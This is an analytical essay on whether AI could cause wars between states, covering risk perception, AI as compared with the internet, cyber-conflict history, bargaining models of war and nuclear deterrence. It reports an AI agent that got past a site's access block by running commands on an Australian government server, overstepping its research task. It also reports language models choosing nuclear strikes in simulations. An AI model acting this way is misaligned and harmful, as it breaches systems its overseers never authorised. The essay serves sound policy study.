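Films and pictures best explain why people fear that a machine will misfire or rebel, but they explain much less about why people worry that an enemy will learn their country's secrets, or why they complain that China would ignore the rules.

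### Dread

Some dangers frighten people far more than their death toll would suggest. The psychologist Paul Slovic summed up years of research on this in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new they are and whether those exposed can control them. Two factors explained most of the differences between hazards. *Dread* is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once. *Unknown risk* is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to show its harm. Lay people's judgments of risk closely followed dread, while experts' judgments were closer to the expected number of deaths.

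An AI system in charge of nuclear weapons would presumably score high on both factors. The British participant who feared the unstoppable bomb expressed almost textbook dread, and contrasted the bomb with everyday AI, which "doesn't kill somebody". Dread may also explain why more people in the 2025 Ipsos survey saw a real threat in a runaway AI defence system than in a war involving their own country, since an ordinary war, though horrible, is familiar and has people in charge of it. A folk realist should have given the opposite answer, because realism is about the danger from rival states.

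If dread drives the fear of an AI war, people may feel afraid first and argue from AI's global reach only when an interviewer asks for reasons. An argument about borders and missing rules would then be a respectable way to explain a fear that began with the thought of a machine and a bomb. This is hard to test with interviews, since people can't easily report what they felt before they had words for it. Dread can make a story about war more gripping, but people feel it about reactors and nerve gas as readily as about AI, so it doesn't explain how they arrive at a story about war or who they think would fight whom.

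### Wars in the news

People may expect war because they see wars. The British groups met less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Bode and colleagues sent out their survey within a year of it. In the Public First polls, expectations of a third world war rose in the United States and Britain between 2025 and 2026. Someone who already expects such a war and then hears about military AI could link the two without any view on how AI affects relations between states.

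The clearest sign that fear of a particular country shapes views of military AI comes from Estonia. Wagner and colleagues studied four Estonian-speaking groups and two Russian-speaking groups. The Russian speakers put more emphasis on spending money on civilian technology instead of weapons, and the researchers suggest that the Estonian speakers were more willing to accept AI weapons for defence because they feared Russia. That is a guess about motives from six groups, but if it is right, the Estonian speakers' views of military AI depended on a fear of Russia that began long before the technology existed.

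The printed British remarks count against this explanation. In them, respondents mention "the enemy" and "the other side" but never Russia or Ukraine, although it was hard to avoid hearing about the war at the time. Bode and colleagues do not report any mention of the war either. Some of their Japanese respondents wrote that there should be no war at all, but the researchers connect these answers with Japan's postwar pacifism and constitution.

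News can also make a danger believable. In July, Engagious tried to persuade its groups of catastrophic risks by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which worked fairly well on liberals and badly on conservatives. In August it described the Hugging Face attack instead. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and a danger that had sounded like conjecture now seemed real. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so this was not a controlled comparison. But it suggests that people who worry about AI and war talk more about faulty machines than about quarrels between governments because they can cite cases of machines going wrong, but not yet a case of two states fighting a war over AI.

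## Is AI global in the way the internet is?

AI crosses borders about as easily as the internet does, largely because it travels over the internet, but control over it is much less widely spread. Most of the computing power behind the strongest systems is in two countries, and the companies that run them can refuse to serve a whole nation. States have quarrelled over the internet for decades without going to war over it, so the comparison isn't clear evidence that AI will lead to war.

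### What people take from the comparison

Comparing AI to the internet can be reassuring. In Anthropic's interviews, the unworried people who made this comparison tended to see AI as a neutral tool.

Most people trust the internet, but with reservations. *Ipsos Global Survey* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) presents results from the Carleton-CIGI-Ipsos survey of 16 countries, which a Canadian university and a Canadian think tank run with the polling firm. Two-thirds of respondents said they trusted the internet, up four points since 2021, but 84% were worried about their privacy online, up 11 points. About half trusted AI, including three-quarters of those in the Middle East and Africa but fewer than a third in North America and Western Europe.

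Hampson and colleagues compare the current unease about AI with 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much private communication the US National Security Agency was collecting. They write that the news shocked users, who looked for encrypted apps and started to censor themselves, and they see the recovery of trust since then as encouraging for AI. Their comparison doesn't address war, and trust is the wrong measure of whether people fear one, because a person can trust the internet to deliver an email and still expect governments to fight over it.

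Few people seem to compare AI to the internet. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They used a program to group answers with similar meanings, then merged the groups into 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot. The internet is not among the 20. The search engine is the most similar metaphor, but people who chose it were thinking of looking things up, and it became less common over the period while teachers, friends and assistants became more common.

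The question was about how AI *works*, so it gave people little reason to think about borders or governments. About a tenth of the answers did not fit any of the 20 groups, and some of those could have mentioned the internet. Still, if many Americans readily compared AI to the internet, the comparison should have shown up among almost 12,000 answers.

Specialists don't much favour the comparison with the internet either. *AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) lists 55 ways in which experts, policymakers and the public have described AI, and the internet isn't one of them. Two of the 55 resemble parts of the argument from global reach. People who call AI "the new electricity" emphasise its use everywhere, in every industry, while people who call it a critical strategic asset, like nuclear weapons, emphasise rivalry between states and races to develop it. The argument from global reach starts from AI being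 used everywhere and concludes that it will set states against each other, which is odd, because nobody expects a war over who has electricity in general.

Metaphors can have practical effects. Maas gives the example of "cyberspace", which the US military treated for over a decade as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. That helped to justify a larger military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. The effect on ordinary people is probably smaller. In a 2011 experiment that Maas describes, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus", but most of the virus group still preferred law and order.

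### Who can reach it, and who can switch it off

Luca Belli, who co-chaired a session of the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, called the internet and AI "two different beasts", a phrase he borrowed from Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols. Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025) records that Belli contrasted the internet's open and decentralised design with AI that a few large companies control. Cerf thought the contrast too stark, since everyone who uses a language model adapts it to their own needs. Users do adapt a chatbot in conversation, but they have no say over whether the company keeps offering it.

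The difference arises because the internet depends on common rules. It consists of a very large number of separate networks that exchange data by following the same protocols. A network that uses its own rules drops out, so even hostile states have a reason to keep to the common ones. An AI model works just as well if no other country's models are compatible with it, so states lack the practical reason for common rules that helped hold the internet together. William Drake, another speaker at the session, warned against assuming that governments want international rules for AI merely because the technology and its problems exist.

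Access is also uneven. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that about six billion people, roughly three-quarters of humanity, were online. About 23,000 of the volunteers in Anthropic's interviews lived in North America and only about 2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly three times as many people. At the forum, Hadia Elminiawi, who spoke about Africa, attributed the differences among African countries to electricity, connections and money.

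The hardware is even more concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models. TSMC makes the most advanced of them in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covered about 500 large AI computing systems and found around 75% of their combined computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Companies owned about 80% of it. The dataset covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese operators may have reasons not to disclose their systems, so the exact shares are uncertain, but only a very large error would make AI computing power as widely spread as the internet.

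This section has so far described AI as an online service, where the model stays in the company's data centre and users send it questions. Some developers instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the model and run it without asking the developer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did this with its R1 model in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion weights, and at one byte each the file takes up

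$$671\times10^{9}\ \text{bytes}\approx 671\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

Downloading a copy of the model's weights from another country takes about 15 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Running the model is harder, because the file is more than 40 times the size of a 16-gigabyte laptop's memory. A university or a mid-sized company can buy suitable hardware, but most individuals have to use a smaller, weaker version, so the weights spread faster to organisations than to individuals.

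In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating there for about a month, until OpenAI made changes. In January 2025 the same authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot, but Italians could still download the company's R1 model and run it on their own machines.

| | The internet | AI as an online service | AI with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Anyone with a connection | Anyone the company agrees to serve | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware |
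| Who controls it? | Many network operators that share protocols | The company, and the government it answers to | Whoever holds a copy |
| Can a state keep it out? | Partly, by filtering or cutting connections | Mostly, by blocking the service | Hardly, once copies are in the country |
| Can its maker withdraw it? | It has no single maker | Yes | No |

The imagined quarrel over an AI system that helps people evade censorship or rob banks would go differently in the last two columns. If the system is an online service, the company could cut off its use abroad after one phone call, so the other government has something definite to demand. If the weights are public, the company's government couldn't satisfy that demand. This should make the demand pointless, though an angry government may not accept that.

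### Power over the hubs

A technology that reaches everywhere can still leave some states much more exposed than others. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman trace this to how networks grow. Banks, firms and internet users all gain most by connecting to whatever already has the most connections, so even a network that looks spread out tends to develop a few hubs that nearly everything passes through. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or cut others off from it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. To do either, the state also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give such orders.

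Farrell and Newman's clearest case is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks send each other payment instructions. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and Europe, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. On the internet, in their account, the United States mainly conducted surveillance, as Snowden's files revealed.

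According to this theory, the internet was never as free of owners as the argument from global reach implies, and AI resembles it in this respect. AI has fewer hubs, and they are easier to find. A government could order a company at home to hand over what foreigners type into its chatbot, or to stop serving a rival country. It can also stop the sale of chips, as the United States has done with export controls on China.

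In the argument from global reach, states collide because AI reaches all of them alike and no one is in charge, so spreading AI more widely would make matters worse. Farrell and Newman's theory instead attributes conflict to inequality, because some states depend on hubs that others control. If dependence is the problem, a country that can run a good open-weight model on its own computers has less to fear from a foreign government and less reason to quarrel with it.

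Neither account alone explains why states would go to war. States often cut others off to pressure them without fighting. The target may also respond without fighting, by looking for another supplier or by building its own supply, which takes years and costs a lot.

### What states have done to each other over the internet

The internet is the best test of the argument from global reach, because most of the argument's premises came true. The technology crossed borders, governments wanted different things from it, and they agreed on few binding rules for how to treat one another online. As expected, governments clashed over it. China built a system to filter foreign websites, and Google stopped running a censored search engine there in 2010 after a hacking attack it traced to China. Russia passed a law in 2019 so that it could run its part of the internet separately. Brazil's president, Dilma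 Rousseff, called off a state visit to Washington after Snowden's files showed that the United States had spied on her.

The most destructive case was NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread far beyond its target and stopped work at companies such as the Danish shipping line Maersk. The White House later put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Western governments publicly blamed Russia, the United States imposed sanctions, and American prosecutors eventually charged six Russian officers, but no country sent troops in response.

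Political scientists have asked whether that restraint is typical. Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war has to be violent, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. No cyberattack on record met all three conditions. Rid classed politically motivated attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers. But part of his conclusion follows from his definition. A cyberattack that isn't an act of war could still provoke a war, as an assassination can.

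For *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found that only 20 pairs had used cyber operations against each other. They recorded 110 incidents, which they grouped into 45 longer disputes, and most were mild. Most disputes were between states in the same region, although a hacker can attack a distant country as easily as a neighbour. States seem to have used a global technology to carry on local quarrels they already had. This may be the hardest finding for the argument from global reach to explain, since it suggests that reach had little to do with which states fought each other.

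No war in those years began with one of the 45 disputes, but 45 is a small number. If each dispute had the same independent chance $p$ of starting a war, the largest value that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none is given by

$$(1-p)^{45}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.064.$$

A risk of around one war in every 16 disputes would therefore be just about compatible with a record of no wars. The count also leaves out operations that nobody discovered or made public.

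Later research offers some reasons for the restraint. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans given hypothetical attacks were less willing to respond with force to a cyberattack than to an attack that did similar damage by other means. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in eastern Ukraine and found that the cyberattacks had no discernible effect on the fighting. Governments may even use cyberattacks to avoid armed force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and US forces reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead.

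One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed hackers working for Hamas, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend. The bombing shows that a government may answer hackers with force once fighting has begun.

All this evidence comes from operations in which people chose the targets and could usually stop. AI may weaken both conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said this time has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Governments will make more mistakes when they have hours to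 respond instead of months, and the slower pace of the internet years may partly explain their good record.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an AI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal test and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When the site blocked access to some of the data, the agent used the public search form, which required no account or password, to run commands on the server. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files, and left a small test file on the server.

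A string of commands crossed the border over the internet, while the model itself stayed with OpenAI. Australia could have banned ChatGPT completely and still suffered the breach, because a ban only protects a country from the AI its own people use. The harm was slight. In the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describes the portal's information as non-sensitive and says that no personal data is believed to have been accessed. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

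OpenAI was slow to account for the incident. Its security staff had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. They told Australia on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for security tips from the public. Officials didn't open the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. OpenAI attributed the delay in notifying Australia to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports, and said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

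It was unclear whether anyone had broken the law. Australia prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles said the incident raised that question. Head Topics reports that federal police didn't open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The site also states that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation doesn't establish that. Burke wanted the criminal law to account for the actions of AI systems, so that nobody could argue they "did not know the computer was loaded".

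Albanese complained to Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and took the matter to the United Nations. Three days before his speech there, Australia had joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call for control of the most advanced models, and the government used the breach to support that decision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November. It plans to make reporting of such incidents compulsory and to create a regulator that can impose penalties, and it may make failing to prevent such incidents an offence. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and conceded that the decision to notify was still up to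 them.

This case supports much of the argument from global reach. An American company's AI entered a foreign government's computer without permission, and no common rule required the company to tell anyone. The breach also added to an existing dispute. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington had already criticised Australia for banning children under 16 from social media and for other rules that affect American technology companies. Yet the breach led only to complaints, a review and a plan for new laws.

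Australia and the United States are allies that share intelligence, so this intrusion was never likely to cause a war. Australia's own systems missed it, and the government learned of it because OpenAI wrote to report it and gave an innocent explanation. A similar intrusion would be more dangerous between less friendly states. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent had broken into an Indian defence ministry server while looking up budget figures. The company might truthfully say that nobody had intended this, but Indian officials would have little reason to believe it. If the company had said nothing, an Indian analyst who found an unexplained test file on the server would have to guess who had put it there, and the obvious suspect would be a foreign spy.

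## How do experts argue that AI could lead to war?

Most scholars of war would dispute the step from colliding interests to fighting in the argument from global reach. States' interests collide constantly, over fish, tariffs and river water, but very few of these quarrels end in war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave what is now the standard explanation. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually some way to divide the disputed thing that both sides would prefer to fighting.

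Suppose two states both want something worth 1. The weaker one would win a war over it with probability 0.2, and fighting would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. War would give the weaker state an average payoff of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the stronger one 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the stronger state takes any share between 0.7 and 0.9 and leaves the rest, both do at least as well as they would by fighting. That range is 0.2 wide, which equals the combined damage to the two sides, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

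An expert who thinks that AI could lead to war has to explain what would keep states from making a deal to avoid it. Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might fail to make one. They may misjudge each other's strength, because each keeps secrets and has reasons to bluff. Or they may see a deal that suits both but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Fearon knew that leaders can be irrational, or can leave the burden of a war to other people, but he set those cases aside. Most expert arguments about AI and war are versions of one of his two reasons.

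### A promise the stronger state won't keep

Trust is hardest when one side is about to become much stronger. That side can promise to be generous later, but by then it will have little reason to keep its word. Robert Powell (2006) traced several seemingly different explanations of war to this problem. They include the temptation to strike first and disputes over territory that makes its owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. In each case, a large, rapid shift in power can make bargaining break down.

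A small example shows how. A rising state and a declining state have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another next year. A war this year would settle both, and a war in either year costs each side 0.1. The rising state would win with probability 0.2 this year and 0.7 next year, when it will also set the terms. If the declining state fights now, it can expect

$$2\times0.8-0.1=1.5.$$

If it waits, the best it can hope for is

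$$1+0.3-0.1=1.2.$$

The rising state can hand over at most the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. Next year it won't need to offer more than 0.2, which is what the declining state could then get by fighting. Peace therefore gives the declining state at most 1.2, less than it expects from war now, so it fights. Both states would have preferred a deal that gave the declining state 1.6 in total and the rising state 0.4, since the rising state expects only 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a war now. But the declining state could reach 1.6 only by receiving 0.6 next year, and nobody could make the rising state hand that over.

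If the rising state's chance of winning goes up only to 0.3, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.6, and peace holds. The turning point is 0.4, double the rising state's chance today. The outcome in this model depends on how much stronger the rising state gets before the two can bargain again.

In this example, the cost of war prevents fighting only if it exceeds 0.6. If a war cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, fighting now would be worth 1.4 to the declining state and waiting 1.1. The gap would stay the same, because a costlier war also weakens that state's threat to fight next year. Above 0.6, the declining state prefers to take this year's prize and get nothing next year. A nuclear war would cost far more than 0.6.

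The example makes strong assumptions. It assumes that both states know the odds and the coming shift for certain, and that both care only about the average outcome. It also assumes that a war settles everything for good, that the rising state can't slow its growth in a way its rival could check, and that the declining state can do no worse next year than get nothing. If the declining state's leaders expect a much stronger rival to conquer or destroy their country, waiting could look worse than even a terrible war.

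A war that a state starts for this reason is called a *preventive war*. In a *preemptive war*, a state expects an attack very soon and tries to strike first.

### Could AI shift power that much?

The most dramatic scenarios involve systems more capable than today's. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and *superintelligence* would do it far better than anyone. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems would design better AI systems, which would then design even better ones more quickly. The country where this happened might gain a decisive lead within months, a shift like the one from 0.2 to 0.7.

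In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) ask whether a state would start a preventive war to stop a rival from developing superintelligence. They see several reasons for doubt. Policymakers tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme. The leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless from outside. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and his co-authors think a government might take such a risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

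RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government on defence, has studied preventive war over AI more than anyone. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make such a war more or less tempting. The newsletter Import AI summarised the answer to whether AI could lead to such a war as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It noted that an adviser who convinces a president that AGI is near and will decide who dominates the world may get the president to take its dangers seriously, but also gives the president a reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues accept the same trade-off, since complacent leaders are less likely to start a preventive war but more likely to lose control of an AI system.

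Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, deny that the shift in power would be sudden. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products across an economy. They argue that adoption takes decades because people and organisations have to change how they work, as factories did when they switched to electricity. If they are right, no country's odds of winning a war will jump in a single year. However, they left out military AI because so much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics, so their argument applies better to economic strength than to weapons.

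Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon wrote a chapter on AGI for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He imagines an AGI system producing a brilliant design for drone swarms. People still have to build the factories, and the armed forces have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, with different departments wanting different things. Intelligence alone doesn't settle those disagreements. He expects a delay between idea and use almost every time, which gives a rival time to respond.

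*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes AI as a technology without any single threshold that gives a decisive advantage. It puts the American lead over China in the best models at two or three months, down from more than a year. A country that is two months behind has little reason to go to war, because it can expect to catch up. But if an intelligence explosion is possible, a two-month lead might be decisive, so the short gap is most reassuring to people who already doubted that an explosion would happen.

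A government that falls behind may also have better options than war. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what they learn, and then use it more effectively. Attacking those companies would interfere with that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI system built by a private company.

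### Misjudged strength

War can also break out without any shift in power if both sides are too confident. Suppose one state thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, the other thinks it has a 60% chance, and each expects a war to do it damage worth 10% of the prize. They will then demand at least 60% and 50% of the prize. Those demands add up to 110%, so no split can satisfy both.

States that disagree about who would win a war can't always settle the question by sharing what they know. Fearon used the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while Japan's generals privately gave themselves about an even chance. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by showing them its plans, because the plans depended on surprise.

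AI could make such mistakes more common. Rendall and colleagues note that spies can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, which even developers' own tests measure badly. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had broken into its military networks. The intruder would face the same problem as Japan, because proving that it could switch off its rival's radar would show the rival what to repair.

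In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether slowing AI development would help. Kreps sees the main danger in a long period before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess at what their rivals have, so she thinks faster and more open progress could make the world more stable. Brundage thinks haste is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. They could both be right, since a fast race shortens the period in which governments misjudge one another but also makes any shift in power more abrupt. In the worked example, an abrupt shift in power causes the war.

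AI might also reduce overconfidence, since better analysis could give governments a more accurate picture of their rivals. Fearon adds in his chapter that when everyone can hack everyone else, no general can be sure that a complicated attack will work, because the other side may have sabotaged the systems it depends on. If that doubt lowers the two estimates above from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.4, a deal becomes possible again. He calls this a mild force for peace that applies only if both sides are about equally good at hacking.

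### Crises that move too fast

In some crises whoever attacks first gains an advantage, and this eats into the room for a deal. Suppose that striking first adds an amount $f$ to either side's chance of winning, which would otherwise be $p$ for one state and $1-p$ for the other. With costs of 0.1 each, both will accept a peaceful division only if it is worth at least as much to each as a surprise attack. Since the shares can't add up to more than 1, this requires

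$$(p+f-0.1)+(1-p+f-0.1)\le 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f\le 0.1.$$

If a surprise attack raises a state's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points, no division of what is in dispute satisfies both states. War can then start even if neither state wants it, because each may fear that the other will attack first and neither can make a binding promise not to.

Automation could make this worse by leaving less time to find out what the other side is doing. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated system that passed every such warning straight to the missile forces would have left no one to make that judgment. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker nuclear state might be tempted to automate its launch decisions anyway, and they name the Soviet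 "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argued that an AI system that modeled its opponents as rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that officials on both sides avoided.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated international crises. This result is a good reason not to give language models control of nuclear weapons. It is much weaker evidence about the likelihood of war, because nothing was at stake in the simulation and no government is known to have given a language model such control. The commentary argues that researchers and policymakers worry about AI launching the missiles and neglect more realistic nuclear threats.

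Mueller assumes that wars don't start by accident, and he finds the historical evidence for this strong. When a machine misfires or a pilot strays across a border, a government still has to decide whether to go to war over it, and it usually decides not to. This weakens the story people most often tell in interviews, in which a faulty computer starts a war. History is less reassuring about nuclear weapons, however, because past governments had days or weeks to decide that an incident was a mistake. If a faulty system launched a missile at a city, the other side would have minutes, and there is no record of how leaders behave after such a launch.

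### Fear for nuclear deterrents

Nuclear states deter one another because each could still destroy its attacker's cities after suffering a first strike. Some analysts fear that AI could end this deterrence, either by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by making missile defence close to perfect. A state that believed its rival was about to gain such an ability would expect to be at the rival's mercy. The worked example leaves out this situation because it assumes that no outcome is worse than zero.

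Fearon's chapter is mostly an argument that AI won't do this. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker has to hit everything, at once, the first time, without ever having tested the plan in real conditions. Suppose the victim has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 100 are destroyed is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

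There would be a 63% chance that at least one survived, and one may be enough to destroy a city. These numbers are invented to illustrate why near-perfect technology isn't enough. The calculation would change if a single cyberattack could disable all the launchers, because their chances of survival would no longer be independent. To guard against this, Fearon proposes that states disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks much more strictly than they do now.

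The defender can also keep making the attacker's task different by building decoys or choosing routes at random. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could move its own to Lake Baikal and the United States could put some in Lake Superior, an idea that Fearon credits to a colleague. Against a perfect missile shield, a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, much as gangs smuggle drugs. Fearon doesn't recommend any of this, and he concedes that the measures states take to restore their deterrents could themselves be dangerous.

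If Fearon is right, a country that gets AGI first can't use it to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, however rich it becomes. He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but it is very hard to invade. Fearon expects AGI to do more harm by helping terrorists and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

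Rendall and colleagues reply that humans who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas who wonder how humans could defeat them. They argue that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Fearon had anticipated a similar argument, and writes that if we may credit AI with any power that physics allows, there is no end to the possible threats, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere by force. The two sides disagree more about who bears the burden of proof than about submarines.

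The risk of war may not depend on who is right in this argument. Mueller's central point is that a leader who wrongly believes a rival is about to neutralise his missiles has the same motive to attack as one who is right. Fearon's reasoning can therefore prevent war only if the people in charge of nuclear weapons find it convincing. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, even by a leader who believes the odds have improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

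### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using states' fear of being overtaken to deter any of them from trying to dominate the world through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the AI company Scale AI. Their proposal, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), is modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. They might start with spying and covert tampering, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because every state would know this, none would try. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

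In the worked example, MAIM replaces the promise that the rising state can't make. If the declining state can always bring its rival's chance of winning back down from 0.7 to 0.3, it has no need to fight now.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks, though, because nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A state considering sabotage must therefore judge from outside whether a data centre is training a better office assistant or a system meant for world domination. If it waits for clear evidence, it may act too late, but acting sooner risks attacking a nuclear power by mistake.

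Deterring the saboteur is also difficult. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assessed MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mueller returned to the subject in the RAND collection. He notes that a state losing the race may be happy for both sides to lose their data centres, since its own were worth less. Threatening to retaliate in kind won't stop such a state, and threatening something much worse may not be credible. The state may also hope to avoid being identified. However, the small, deniable attacks that are hardest to deter will probably do the least damage, which limits their appeal.

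Mueller sorts the ways to prevent such attacks into three groups. A government can protect its AI industry with stronger defences and spare capacity, but this is expensive and an attacker can still look for a weak point. It can threaten to punish an attacker. Or it can reassure its rivals, for example by sharing technology or showing them what it is doing. These methods can conflict. Bunkers make a country's data centres safer from sabotage, but under MAIM its rivals stay calm because they are able to sabotage those data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept this and would deliberately leave the data centres vulnerable, which seems a lot to ask of the companies that pay for them.

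Governments have attacked dangerous projects in other countries before. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Neither attack led to a wider war between the countries involved. In June 2025, however, an Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme and armed forces began twelve days of open war. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. These cases suggest that a state might well sabotage a weaker country's AI projects, but they give little reason to expect open attacks between the United States and China.

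Other proposals are meant to make the question less urgent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would replace the threat of attack with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, without counting on winning the race or slowing it down. This aim is modest, but it addresses the weak point in the worked example, because a country that expects to survive being overtaken has less reason to fight before it happens.

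### Structural risk

None of these routes to war requires anyone to misuse AI or any system to malfunction, so they are what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that people who think only of misuse and accidents look at the last step before the harm. Such people therefore propose remedies for that step, such as ethics guidelines for engineers or punishment for offenders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted them to ask also what had made that step so likely.

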